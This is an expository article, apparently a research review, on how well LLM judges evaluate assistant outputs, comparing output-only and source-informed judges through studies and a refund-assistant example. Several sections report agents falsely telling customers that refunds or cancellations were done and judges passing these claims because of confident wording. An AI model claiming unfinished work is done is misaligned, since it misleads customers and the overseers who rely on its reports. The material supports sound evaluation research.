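A judge can detect a refusal in any wording, which a string match can't do. But it can only assess whether refusing was right if it is given the rule. Suppose the assistant tells the owner of the 45-day-old coat, "You're within our 60-day limit, so your refund is approved." This reply would be correct at a shop with a 60-day limit, but it is wrong here because the refund assistant's shop has a 30-day limit.

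An output-only judge receives identical text in the two cases, so it passes the reply with the same probability, *r*, in both. Its chance of a right verdict is *r* at the first shop and 1 − *r* at the second, which averages 0.5 whatever *r* is. This average is called balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of good outputs that a judge passes and the share of bad outputs that it catches. On pairs like this one, every output-only judge scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss. A judge can beat 0.5 only if it has other information, such as general knowledge of the subject or odd wording that tends to accompany mistakes.

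*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this on a simulated refund desk. A script handled each request correctly by verifying the customer, looking up the order, reading the policy, checking eligibility, and then issuing the refund or passing the case to a person. A program then put one fault into copies of these runs, for example by skipping the eligibility check. In 200 of the 300 faulty runs, the final reply was exactly the same as in the correct run.

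An output-only judge, a mid-sized Qwen model, flagged between 34% and 76% of these 200 faults, depending on their type. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so these rates are not evidence that it could detect the faults. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of 100 correct runs. Mohammadi later reran the output-only judge on a newer version of the software that runs the model. This time it flagged between 20% and 26% of the faults, and it was still no more likely to flag a faulty run than the correct run it came from.

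### The same judge with and without the source

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, of the company Hosho, made a similar comparison in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), using text whose errors people or programs had already identified. They used seven public datasets of answers based on retrieved passages, translations, news summaries, claims about documents, replies to questions and in dialogues, responses to detailed instructions, and arithmetic solutions. They kept the model and the grading prompt the same and changed only whether the judge saw the source, the material that the output had to respect.

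In one case, a user wanted to know what homeowners typically pay to build an extra storey. The application retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to say. A judge shown only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When also shown the passages, it pointed out that the first gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

| Material judged | Balanced accuracy, output only | Balanced accuracy, with source |
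|---|---|---|
| Claims about documents (three judges) | 0.565–0.587 | 0.775–0.795 |
| Sentences in news summaries | 0.565 | 0.769 |
| Answers to questions | 0.645 | 0.852 |
| Replies in dialogues | 0.614 | 0.639 |
| Summaries of long documents | 0.689 | 0.700 |

The gains in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge couldn't make use of sources that long. For translations out of English, showing the judge the source lowered the share of errors it found by 7 to 11 percentage points.

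The three judges in the first row were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as the Gemini model. Opus had the highest score without the document, 0.587, but the lowest score with the document was 0.775. Three models are too few to establish the best score a judge could reach without the document. A model with more general knowledge might recognise more false claims about famous events, but that knowledge wouldn't help it recognise a wrong refund limit.

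On the same claims, showing the Gemini judge the document reduced both kinds of error. It wrongly rejected 43% of the supported claims without the document and 15% with it. Its balanced accuracy implies that it caught about 58% of the unsupported claims without the document and 74% with it. On news summaries, the only benefit was fewer false alarms. The judge flagged 80% of the correct sentences without the article and 31% with it, but it also caught a slightly smaller share of the wrong sentences.

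The study's result for answers based on retrieved passages is weaker, because it depends on how the judge's complaints were matched to errors that people had marked. When a small model did the matching, showing the judge the source seemed to raise the number of errors found from 366 to 514 out of 562. The gain disappeared under a stricter method, which looked for overlap with the quoted text. The figures for claims about documents don't depend on this matching, because the dataset includes a label for each claim.

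### Which material the judge needs

Giving a judge more context doesn't always help. On the question-answering data, a judge shown the question and the answer scored 0.645, while one shown only the answer scored 0.790. The judge shown the question rejected 54% of the correct answers. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led it to produce its own answer and mark down any that didn't match, though the two prompts also differed in wording.

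They also gave the judge a document of the right type and length that belonged to a different question. False alarms per error-free answer rose from 12.4 to 20.9, compared with 7.5 with the right document. (The numbers are high because they combine the complaints from three runs.) The judge also found more of the real errors, 76% rather than 61%, apparently because it was flagging more text overall. So if a fault in the shop's test code attached the delivery policy to the judge's prompt instead of the refund policy, the judge might catch more failures while its verdicts became less reliable. An outdated refund policy would cause a different problem by making a wrongful refund look justified.

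The judge may not need the whole source. It found 92.7% of the errors when it saw the full source, and 90.8% when it saw only the three sentences most similar to each claim, about 11% of the text. This small drop is weak evidence that the selected sentences are enough, because the judge still found 87% of the errors when it saw only the other 89% of the text. False alarms are more informative. They rose from 3.36 per error-free answer with the full source to 3.73 with the selected sentences, but nearly tripled with the remaining text.

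Choosing sentences by similarity would be risky for the shop. A reply about a 60-day limit resembles the line in the old policy that states that limit, but has little in common with the rule about effective dates, so the selection could easily include the old line and omit the rule. The judge's prompt should always contain the rule, even if the shop trims other text. Asking the judge to cite a numbered sentence for each complaint is safer, and it cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 with almost no loss of recall.

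A reference answer helps only when there is one right answer. The questions in the question-answering data each had one, and the judge scored 0.919 when given the reference instead of the source, compared with 0.852 when given the source. News articles can be summarised well in many ways, and showing the judge a well-written reference summary along with the article lowered its score from 0.769 to 0.618, because it began rejecting accurate sentences that were not in the reference. A reference therefore suits the decision on the 45-day-old coat, which has one right answer, better than it would suit an open question about how returns work.

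### Acting on an uninformed judge's feedback

Some applications send a judge's complaints back to the model and ask it to revise its answer. Kumar and colleagues measured the effect on 1,080 responses from two small open models. The instructions for these responses contained 1,664 constraints, such as limits on length or required keywords, that a program could check. The output-only judge saw the response but not the instructions. A control group received no feedback, only a request to revise. The researchers repeated the experiment with questions and with arithmetic:

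| Feedback before one revision | Constraints satisfied | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic solved correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Original responses) | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Output-only judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge shown the source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Request to revise, nothing else | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Program's list of actual failures | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The uninformed judge's feedback led the models to fix 90 constraints and break 331, while the bare request to revise led them to fix 98 and break 56. In 185 of the 331 cases, the judge had flagged a constraint that the response already satisfied. The other 146 were side effects of edits aimed at something else. When the process was repeated on a subset of 300 responses, the share of constraints satisfied fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

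Few teams would hide the user's request from a judge, so the researchers also ran a version closer to practice. The judge saw the request with its constraints removed, as if the tester had forgotten to include a system prompt containing them. A judge that sees the customer's message but not the shop's five rules is in the same position. In the experiment, the judge's feedback still lowered the share of constraints satisfied by 8 percentage points, and two repeat runs gave almost the same figure.

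The other two columns limit this conclusion. On questions, the uninformed judge's feedback did about as much harm as a bare request to revise, and on arithmetic the bare request did far more harm. On the constraints, feedback from the judge given the source was not clearly better than a bare request. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini as the judge, informed feedback improved results on all three tasks and uninformed feedback again lowered them, although the drop on arithmetic could be due to chance.

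Before running their experiments, Kumar and colleagues wrote down predictions with numerical pass marks. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met their mark and 50 went in the predicted direction. Many of the failed predictions were based on a theory of control systems. The basic comparison on claims about documents met its marks, as did the prediction that, on the constraints, uninformed feedback would do more harm than a bare request. The result for 11% of the source missed its mark because false alarms rose. The researchers kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when they wrote them, but reporting so many failures makes selective reporting less likely.

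### Faults that informed judges passed

A judge that sees the right material can still fail to make the right comparison. In another of Mohammadi's experiments, the judge saw every step of the refund desk's work, but its instructions were to report a fault only if the final reply gave it reason to. It flagged all 100 refunds that were for the wrong amount or lacked the eligibility check, but only 6 of 50 runs in which the agent had looked up the order a second time instead of reading the policy. With instructions to check each step, it flagged all 50 of those runs.

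With the step-by-step instruction, the judge still missed most false statements in the agent's replies. In 50 runs the agent did everything correctly but added a false statement to its reply, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order." The judge could see that no such cancellation had taken place. It caught one of the four invented sentences all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 combined appearances. The judge was a small model by current standards, and four sentences are a narrow sample. The shop can reduce the risk by asking the judge one question about the agent's actions and a separate one about what the agent told the customer.

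A rubric can also lack a suitable category for the problems a judge finds. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a food-ordering assistant run by their company, Lumivate. Its judge scored each conversation on three qualities: understanding the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation. Across 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs. A keyword search classed 114 of these notes as about the order confirmation or the cart's contents, and the judge had put 113 of those 114 under brand voice.

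The pass/fail check ignored the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the program crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed assertion, so it passed all 220. In an earlier batch of 100 conversations, it had flagged none, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. A note about a suspected bug isn't a confirmed defect, so these counts don't measure how good the judge was. But they show that a team can pay for a judge and get no protection from it because the check ignores its scores.

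*MintEval* (Wang, Wang and He, 2026) gives the starkest example of a judge that had the information and missed the fault. Wang, Wang and He asked models to write trading programs from instructions in traders' slang. They ran each program alongside a correct one on the same market data and compared what the two did every 15 minutes. They counted a program as a silent failure if it ran without errors but agreed with the correct one less than 90% of the time, ignoring periods when neither held or wanted a position. One such program waited for the price to break above a recent maximum, but included the current price in that maximum, so the break could never happen.

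They then gave the instructions and the code to a judge, Claude Sonnet 4, using the grading prompt from an earlier benchmark:

| Program written by | Correct programs passed | Silent failures passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 145 of 145 | 55 of 55 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 43 of 43 | 120 of 120 |

The judge rejected all seven examples in which Wang and colleagues paired an instruction with code for a different kind of strategy. It could recognise code for the wrong strategy, but it missed faults in code that implemented the right one. It passed all 175 faulty programs, so its true detection rate is unlikely to be above about 2%. A few of the failures may reflect ambiguous instructions. The judge was also an older model with its reasoning mode turned off, and a stronger one might catch some of these faults.

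Similarly, a refund reply may mention the policy, the purchase date and the limit but compare them incorrectly. A judge that checks only whether those parts are present will pass the reply, but code that subtracts the purchase date from the request date will catch the error.

### Agents that claim unfinished work is done

An assistant may also tell a customer that it has issued a refund when it has not. Advani (2026) calls this a false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. Advani examined 9,876 published runs of customer-service agents on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The benchmark compares the final state of a database with the correct one. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of these they told the customer the work was done.

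Five judge models classified each run in a sample by whether the agent had completed the task, and gave a confidence rating with each verdict. Advani converted each verdict into a suspicion score and measured the judges by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the tester's threshold for raising an alarm.

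The highest score for any judge with any prompt was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it couldn't see the agent's closing message. The prompts included a checklist and an instruction to go through the run turn by turn. Three judges also received the full task specification, including the list of actions the agent should have taken. This raised Sonnet's score from 0.576 to 0.632 and GPT-4o's from 0.488 to 0.529, but left a Llama model's unchanged. With about 100 runs of each type, each score has a margin of error of roughly 0.08, so the improvements could be due to chance.

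Advani attributes the failure to confident language. Three of the judges gave much lower suspicion scores to failed runs that ended with a phrase like "has been processed" than to failed runs in which the agent admitted it couldn't help. That would explain why Sonnet did slightly better without the closing message.

A far simpler program did better than any of the judges. It counted words and pairs of words in the agent's closing message and learned which ones tended to accompany false successes. Its AUROC was 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. If reviewers had time to read only the most suspicious 10% of runs, they would find 72% of the false successes using the program's ranking and 13% using the best judge's. Half of the runs the program flagged would be false alarms.

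The labels behind the 0.83 figure came from string matching. Advani counted a failed run as a false success if its closing message matched a list of phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" and contained no phrase that admitted failure. A human reviewer agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample, but the sample excluded the 21% of failures that the patterns couldn't classify. The real successes didn't have to match any phrases, so part of the program's score may come from learning the patterns that produced the labels. Removing its 30 most useful terms changed the score by only 0.001, which is some evidence against this. However, Advani tested this on a random split of the runs, where the program could also benefit from having seen the same tasks in training.

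The program also depends on the vocabulary of the conversations it was trained on. When it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC was at most about 0.70. On a second benchmark, where the labels came from a database field instead of text, a similar program scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54. However, that benchmark tested whether an agent that had failed would admit it, which is a different question. The shop's staff could use a word-counting program to decide which conversations to read first, but checking the payment system for the refund is more reliable than either the program or a judge.

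### How often judges approve good and bad outputs

These judges tended to approve, and other studies have measured this tendency by reporting results for good and bad outputs separately. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to judge feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

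Overall agreement with human reviewers hides this weakness because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of good outputs and rejects 25% of bad ones agrees with the reviewers

0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25 = 90.7%

of the time. A judge that approves everything, and therefore catches nothing, agrees with them 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, more than any other model, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. With these proportions its overall agreement would be about 82%, so a team choosing by agreement would discard the judge that catches the most faults.

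Combining judges by majority vote made little difference, because most of them approved the same bad outputs. The majority rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting an output whenever at least 4 of the 14 judges objected raised this to 30.9%, while accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of four using the same labelled data, so it may work less well elsewhere.

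More recent models do better, at least on some tasks. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, tested 27 judges on 1,019 runs in which agents operated computers and phones. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreement. A separate analysis covered 284 hard cases, most of which had initially divided the labellers:

| Judge | Overall accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Failures caught, hard cases |
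|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 97.5% | 80.3% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 86.8% | 87.9% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% | 69.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 1.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 had almost the same overall accuracy, but Sonnet missed about 20% of the failures and GPT-5 about 12%. Across all the judges, false passes outnumbered false alarms by three to one, and the most common mistake was accepting an incomplete task. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) adds another kind of mistake, overlooking a condition such as "cheapest" or a particular date, which is closer to the refund assistant's problem.

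The results for Opus 4.8 suggest that the low scores in Advani's study don't reflect a general limit on judges. The tasks, evidence and models all differed, so we can't tell which of these explains the gap. Sun and colleagues suggest, as Advani does, that judges rely too much on the agent's own account. Removing both the agent's written reasoning and its actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average. Removing only the reasoning lowered it by 1.8 points, so the judges seem to have relied more on the record of the agent's actions.

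The grading prompt also affects how often a judge approves. Testers often include a few worked examples with verdicts in it. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a set of examples weighted towards acceptance raised the judge's approval rate 29.5 points above the human rate on one dataset and 19.5 points on another. An equal weighting towards rejection hardly changed the approval rate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten models the right answers to difficult exam questions and asked them to grade another model's attempts. More detailed grading instructions reduced the share of errors that were false passes by 28.9 points, with little change in accuracy. The average accuracy of 96.5% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers treated the judges' own majority verdict as correct wherever at least 90% of the set-ups agreed.

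MagicSchool's judges had the opposite problem of too many false alarms. This may be partly because of what they were asked, as well as because real failures were rare in its traffic. Each of those judges looked for a particular fault, and the judges that rejected 80% of correct sentences in news summaries had a list of defects to find. The judges in Advani's study had to say whether an agent had completed its task. Models may be more inclined to report faults when asked to find them and to agree when asked to confirm success, but none of these studies tested this by changing only the question.

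A shop therefore can't assume that its judge is too lenient or too strict. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting the rates of false passes and false alarms separately, overall and for each line of a checklist. The shop can measure the false-pass rate on replies it knows break a rule. If the judge caught 45 of 50 replies that break the refund limit, its true detection rate for such replies would probably lie between 79% and 96%.

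## Judges that accept confident, grounded and wrong answers

A judge that sees the retrieved documents can check an answer against them, but the documents may themselves be wrong for the case. Testing tools usually turn this check into a grounding score, often called faithfulness. A model splits the answer into separate claims, decides whether the documents support each one, and calculates

grounding score = claims that the documents support / all claims in the answer.

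*A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) describes AuditKIT, a testing library. Its version of the score fails a claim if the documents contradict it or do not mention it. Even this strict version does not measure whether an answer is correct.

After the engineer deletes the refund assistant's fifth rule, the owner of the 45-day-old coat might receive this reply: "Our refund limit is 60 days. You bought the coat 45 days ago, which is within the limit, so you qualify for a refund." It makes four claims:

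1. The limit is 60 days. The superseded policy supports this.
2. The customer bought the coat 45 days ago. The order record supports this.
3. The purchase is within the limit. This follows from the policy and the order record.
4. The customer qualifies for a refund. The superseded policy grants refunds within its limit.

The wrong answer scores 4/4. Before the deletion, the assistant would have said the limit was 30 days and refused the refund, which also scores 4/4. A test suite that tracked only this score would show no change.

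This calculation assumes the judge accepts a claim if any document supports it. If the retriever returned both policies, a careful judge might detect that the current one contradicts the reply. But unless the tester adds the fifth rule to the grading prompt, the judge has no more basis than the assistant for choosing the current policy.

The wrong answer can even score higher than the correct one. Suppose the retriever returns only the superseded policy, but the assistant correctly refuses because an example elsewhere in its prompt mentions 30 days. The documents support only the correct reply's claim about the purchase date, so that reply scores 0.25, while the wrong one still scores 1.0.

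Every claim also has the same weight, so a reply with 19 supported statements about packaging and postage and one invented promise of a refund scores 0.95.

### Five routes to the wrong answer

An assistant can have documents behind its answer and still be wrong for several reasons, and a grounding judge can catch only some of them:

| Route | Example from the refund assistant | Do the retrieved documents support the reply? |
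|---|---|---|
| Outdated document | It applies the superseded 60-day limit | Yes |
| Wrong document | It applies the limit for business customers to a private one | Yes |
| Missing exception | It refunds an engraved bracelet on day 10, because the retriever found the 30-day limit but not the page that excludes engraved goods | Yes |
| Misapplied rule | It states the 30-day limit and the purchase date, then approves a refund on day 45 | The facts, but not the conclusion |
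| Answer instead of declining | It applies the 30-day limit to a parcel lost in the post, which no document covers | The limit, but not its use here |

Even a judge that works perfectly will pass an answer based on an outdated document, the wrong document or material that omits an exception. The judge can catch these errors only if the tester gives it better material. When the assistant misapplies a rule or answers a question that its documents don't cover, the judge has enough information to detect the error, so a pass is the judge's mistake.

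Outdated documents are a particular problem where rules change often. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) built a test of questions about fire-safety law in South Korea, which replaced its national fire code with two new ones in 2022. They found that commercial search engines often ranked pages about the old code highest because those pages had accumulated years of clicks. Language models trained mostly on older text also quoted obsolete standards.

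Retrievers often miss documents too. In the same study, the better of two standard retrievers found only 54% of the relevant legal provisions in its top ten results, because a law often leaves the details to another document that uses different vocabulary. When GPT-4o received the top five search results instead of the right provisions, the share of its answers that a judge marked correct fell from 59% to 44%. Retrievers can miss the answer even in a tiny document store. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Its retriever returned six of only ten stored passages each time, yet for 4 of 36 answerable questions none of the six contained the answer.

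An assistant should decline to answer when a necessary document is missing. Chae and colleagues tested this with 3,395 multiple-choice questions that each required two linked documents. For example, one rule depends on whether a storey's openings exceed a thirtieth of its floor area, but a different decree defines floor area. The researchers withheld the second document, added the option "cannot be determined", and told the models to choose it if the text did not contain the answer. GPT-4o chose that option 72% of the time, and four open models chose it between 43% and 54% of the time. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and the models are no longer current, so the rates may not apply to newer systems.

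A grounding judge can detect a missing definition more easily than a missing exception. If the assistant makes up a definition of floor area, no document supports it and the score drops. An assistant that never saw the page about engraved goods doesn't need to make anything up, because the 30-day rule looks complete without that page.

### Judging against the original passages

In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) measured how well judges catch this kind of error when they have the right documents. They took 300 questions from a public collection that supplies supporting passages for each one. For each question, a model chose a fact that the answer depended on and rewrote every passage that mentioned it. In one case, it changed the 2024 rise in attendance at US women's professional basketball games from 48% to 35%. Automatic checks confirmed that 275 of the 300 alterations were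 consistent and left no trace of the original fact.

GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then answered the questions using the altered passages. The same three models judged every answer. As judges, they were given the question, the answer and the original passages, and had to report any factual error. They were not told that anything had been altered.

The answering models did not always repeat the false fact. Some declined to answer or avoided the point, and a few gave the true figure from memory. The judges flagged answers that plainly adopted the false claim in 1,025 of 1,212 verdicts (84.6%), but flagged only 67% when an answer gave both the true and the false version. When they flagged an error, they cited an altered passage at least 94% of the time, so they were usually objecting to the right thing.

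The miss rate of about 15% may be a slight overestimate. A reviewer examined nine misses, confirmed six, and attributed some of the others to errors by the model that had labelled the answers. Nine cases are too few to correct the figure.

An ordinary grounding judge would have seen the same altered passages as the answering models. Selvam and Ghosh didn't test such a judge, but it would probably have found the answer supported, because every passage that mentioned attendance would give the same 35% figure as the answer. The 84.6% therefore estimates what a judge can catch when the tester supplies documents known to be right. It provides little evidence about a judge that relies on whatever the retriever found.

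Conversely, judges with the altered passages would probably have flagged most of the 14 answers that gave the true fact despite those passages. Judges with the original passages flagged none of them in 42 verdicts.

Giving a judge only the right documents can cause a different problem. Eighteen answers reported that the passages were inconsistent. When such an answer avoided the false claim, the judges still flagged it in 46 of 51 verdicts, which was reasonable given that the passages they saw were consistent. A refund assistant that truthfully tells a customer "I have found two policies that disagree" could be flagged in the same way if its judge sees only the current policy.

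### Leniency towards a judge's own model

Teams often use the same model to write answers and to judge them. Selvam and Ghosh found no clear evidence that models are more lenient towards their own answers. They compared the three judges' verdicts on each answer, because average scores also depend on how good each model's answers are and how strict each judge is. Among answers that adopted the false claim, the judge that was the same model as the writer flagged 0.5 percentage points fewer than the other two did on average, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points fewer to 1.7 points more.

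The differences are larger for individual models, mostly because Gemini was the strictest judge of all three models' answers. Gemini flagged 6 points more of its own errors than the other judges did, while GPT and Grok each flagged nearly 4 points fewer of theirs.

Selvam and Ghosh also found that, among answers that avoided the false claim, judges flagged their own model's answers 4.3 points less often than the other judges did. They don't count this as leniency, because the labels recorded only whether an answer contained the planted claim, while the judges were looking for any error. A reviewer checked 25 flags on answers without the planted claim and found that 22 pointed to a different, real error. But if most of the flags were right, a judge that raises fewer of them on its own model's answers is missing more errors there, which leaves some doubt about whether the judges were lenient.

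Farinas and colleagues also looked for self-preference, after GPT-5.4 ranked its own answers first among those of seven models. Two judges from other companies ranked GPT-5.4 first as well. Its lead over the next model was smaller than the variation between runs, so this study also leaves open whether judges favour their own answers.

### Two studies that compared judges with people

The student assistant's answers show how far grounding and correctness can differ. Three people scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether the assistant's documents supported it and, separately, on whether it was accurate. GPT-5.4 scored the same answers as a judge, with the retrieved passages in front of it:

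| | Human average | Judge average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 1.632 | 1.667 | 0.035 |
| Correctness | 1.240 | 1.442 | 0.202 |

On the ten questions about exam deferral, all three human raters gave every answer full marks for groundedness, but the average correctness score was only 1.367. A grounding judge that agreed perfectly with the raters would have reported no problem on these questions.

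Despite the small difference on groundedness, the judge disagreed with the human consensus on some answers. It gave the same score on 28 of 39 answers for groundedness and on only 18 of 43 for correctness. People also found correctness harder to score, and were unanimous on 56% of answers, compared with 90% for groundedness. Still, the judge's average correctness score was higher than even the most generous person's average of 1.302, so the judge seems to have been too lenient as well as inconsistent.

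The study includes something close to a regression test. The assistant used a compressed version of a small Llama model, which is cheaper to run. The researchers also tested the uncompressed version, which people scored 1.434 for correctness. Switching from the uncompressed version to the compressed one would therefore lower the human score by about 0.19 points. The judge's scores for the two versions differed by only about 0.04, which is within the normal variation between runs. Farinas and colleagues warn that the judge's scores understate how much compression reduces correctness. The two versions also ran on different providers and slightly different code, so compression may not explain the whole loss.

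These numbers are rough because the study used only 43 questions, one assistant and documents that the researchers wrote themselves. The ten deferral answers are still a clear example, because nobody disputed that the documents supported them.

Chae and colleagues had a much better source of correct answers. South Korea's National Fire Agency replies publicly to questions about the law, and the researchers collected 876 of these exchanges. They gave a GPT-4o judge the question, the official reply and a model's answer, and asked it to return 1 if the answer was correct and sufficiently complete, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers then checked the judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers, using the official replies and the relevant laws:

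| | People marked it correct | People marked it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge passed it** | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| **Judge failed it** | 10.8% | 27.1% |

People marked 28.0% of the answers wrong and 72.0% correct. The judge passed about 3% of the wrong answers (0.9% of all answers) and failed 15% of the correct ones (10.8% of all answers). So about 29% of the judge's failures were false alarms.

Many of the false alarms occurred when the official reply was brief. If a model's answer included correct details that the official reply had left out, the judge tended to treat them as errors. The few false passes were often generic answers that lacked something essential, such as the ministry responsible.

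The student and legal studies used different judges, questions and scales, so we can't be sure that official answers caused the difference in their results. Still, the difference fits the earlier result in which a judge graded factual questions more accurately with a reference answer than with the source. A reference answer also avoids the basic weakness of the grounding score, because it doesn't depend on what the application retrieved.

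### Repeated answers from the same wrong document

Asking a model the same question several times works poorly as a way to catch wrong answers if every attempt uses the same bad document. Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, calls this retrieval lock-in. The method assumes that a model that is guessing will give different answers.

One question was which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The correct answer is Seti I, but the retriever returned material on Ramesses II, whose temple is nearby. The model answered "Ramesses II" all five times.

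The probability of each answer is an average over the sets of documents the retriever might return, weighted by how likely each set is. If the retriever returns one set 98% of the time, the output shift between the system's answers and those produced from that set alone is at most 2 percentage points. Repeating the query then shows how the model's answers vary when it reads the same documents, but almost nothing about whether those are the right documents.

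Julka tested two retrieval systems on six sets of medical and general-knowledge questions, using GPT-4o-mini to write the answers. With an ordinary retriever, 59% of the wrong answers showed no disagreement across five attempts, compared with 42% for a retriever that follows links between people, places and concepts. More attempts helped only a little. On one set, 68% of the ordinary retriever's errors still showed no disagreement after 20 attempts. These rates are upper limits on lock-in, because a model can also repeat an error of its own when the documents are fine.

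To look for errors that repetition misses, Julka compared each answer with the retrieved passages. A small model labelled each passage as supporting the answer, contradicting it or neither, and the program calculated

risk = ½ × (1 − (supporting passages − contradicting passages) / all passages).

The risk is 0 if every passage supports the answer, 1 if every passage contradicts it, and 0.5 if support and contradiction balance. In the Osireion case, the passages contradicted the model's answer, so the risk was 1 and the check caught the error. In a case about the Baltic Cup football tournament, the passages supported the wrong answer, so the risk was 0. The check flagged 67 of the 141 repeated errors from the link-following system.

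This formula gives every passage equal weight, whatever its date or authority, and the wrongful refund shows why that isn't enough. If the retriever returns both policies, one supports the 60-day limit and one contradicts it, so the risk is 0.5. If it also returns an old help page that repeats the 60-day limit, the risk falls to 0.33.

Julka also tried accepting an answer only if the attempts varied little, the passages did not, on balance, contradict the answer, and the link-following system could connect the question to the answer. This rule accepted 86 of 1,117 answers, and 79 of those (91.9%) were correct, compared with 69.7% of all answers. But 48 of the 86 came from the medical set that Julka had used to tune the third check. On the other sets, 31 of 38 accepted answers (81.6%) were correct. A shop that relied on a rule like this would have to send about 92% of its replies to a person.

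### Exceptions to exceptions

A judge with all the right documents may still fail to apply them. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tests how well models follow rules whose exceptions have their own exceptions. It calls the typical failure "exception chain collapse".

In one test, the models read an invented law on certifying spacecraft crews:

- A: An applicant needs 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
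- B: Applicants aged 60 or over are exempt.
- C: The age exemption doesn't apply to orbital missions.
- D: Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt, whatever their age and mission.

An applicant therefore satisfies the law if A is true, if D is true, or if B is true and C is false. A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies through D. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rejected this applicant in all three runs, apparently because they treated the exemption for experienced pilots as if it depended on age. GPT-5.4 was right every time. In March 2026, Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 such cases right. It then failed all 70 reruns of the other seven cases, so majority voting would not have helped.

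Prompting the model to consider each exemption separately cut wrongful rejections from seven to four but caused 20 wrongful approvals. Overall accuracy fell from 90% to 65%.

The results changed within weeks. In April, Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 cases right with the same prompt and model name, and the newer Opus 4.7 got all 68. Simpson and colleagues then wrote 20 harder cases about construction insurance. In one, a clause seemed to restore cover because the project was large, but the claim had already failed an earlier condition. Three of the four set-ups they tested, including Opus 4.7, approved this claim. Across all 20 cases, each set-up made at most two mistakes.

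These results need some caution because Simpson and colleagues work for a company whose product competes with this use of language models. The product turns laws into formal logic and evaluates them exactly, and its perfect scores show only that it agrees with rules the team itself wrote. The team also withdrew an earlier finding about reasoning effort after failing to reproduce it.

The models in this study were deciding cases, not judging other models' decisions. But a judge checking an eligibility decision must work through the same steps, so it is reasonable to expect similar mistakes. If it makes the same mistake as the assistant, it will pass a wrong answer whose quoted clauses are all genuine. The finding that judges show little leniency towards their own model offers limited reassurance here, because those judges had to compare a stated fact with a passage, and the test did not cover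 shared errors of reasoning.

### Confident wording

The grounding formula does not measure tone. "The limit is 60 days" and "As far as I can tell, the limit is 60 days" make the same claim about the policy, so a judge that applied the formula exactly would score them equally.

It is less certain whether real judges ignore tone. The earlier finding that judges accepted confident claims of completed work doesn't settle this, because when an agent admits failure, both the tone and the information given to the judge change. Selvam and Ghosh's results don't isolate tone either. Their judges flagged 35% of the refusals that avoided the false claim, so cautious wording did not guarantee a pass, but many of these refusals wrongly said the evidence was insufficient.

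To test directly whether an assertive tone sways a judge, researchers could take a set of wrong answers, write a hesitant and an assertive version of each with the same claims, and give both to the same judge. McNemar's test would then show whether the judge passed the assertive versions more often. The shop could run this experiment on its own judge with 50 incorrect refund replies.

A judge that treated confidence as evidence would rely on an inconsistent signal. In one of Julka's tests, the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well on medical questions (AUROC 0.89), but did little better than chance on questions that required combining several facts. Chae and colleagues found that further training on legal text made two models more accurate when they had all the documents, but less likely to decline to answer when one was missing. They suggest that fluent,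 specialised wording could make such answers more persuasive, though they did not test this.

To keep tone out of the final comparison, the shop can have the assistant return its decision as a separate field, or use a model to extract the decision from the reply. Ordinary code can then compare "approve" or "refuse" with the expected result.

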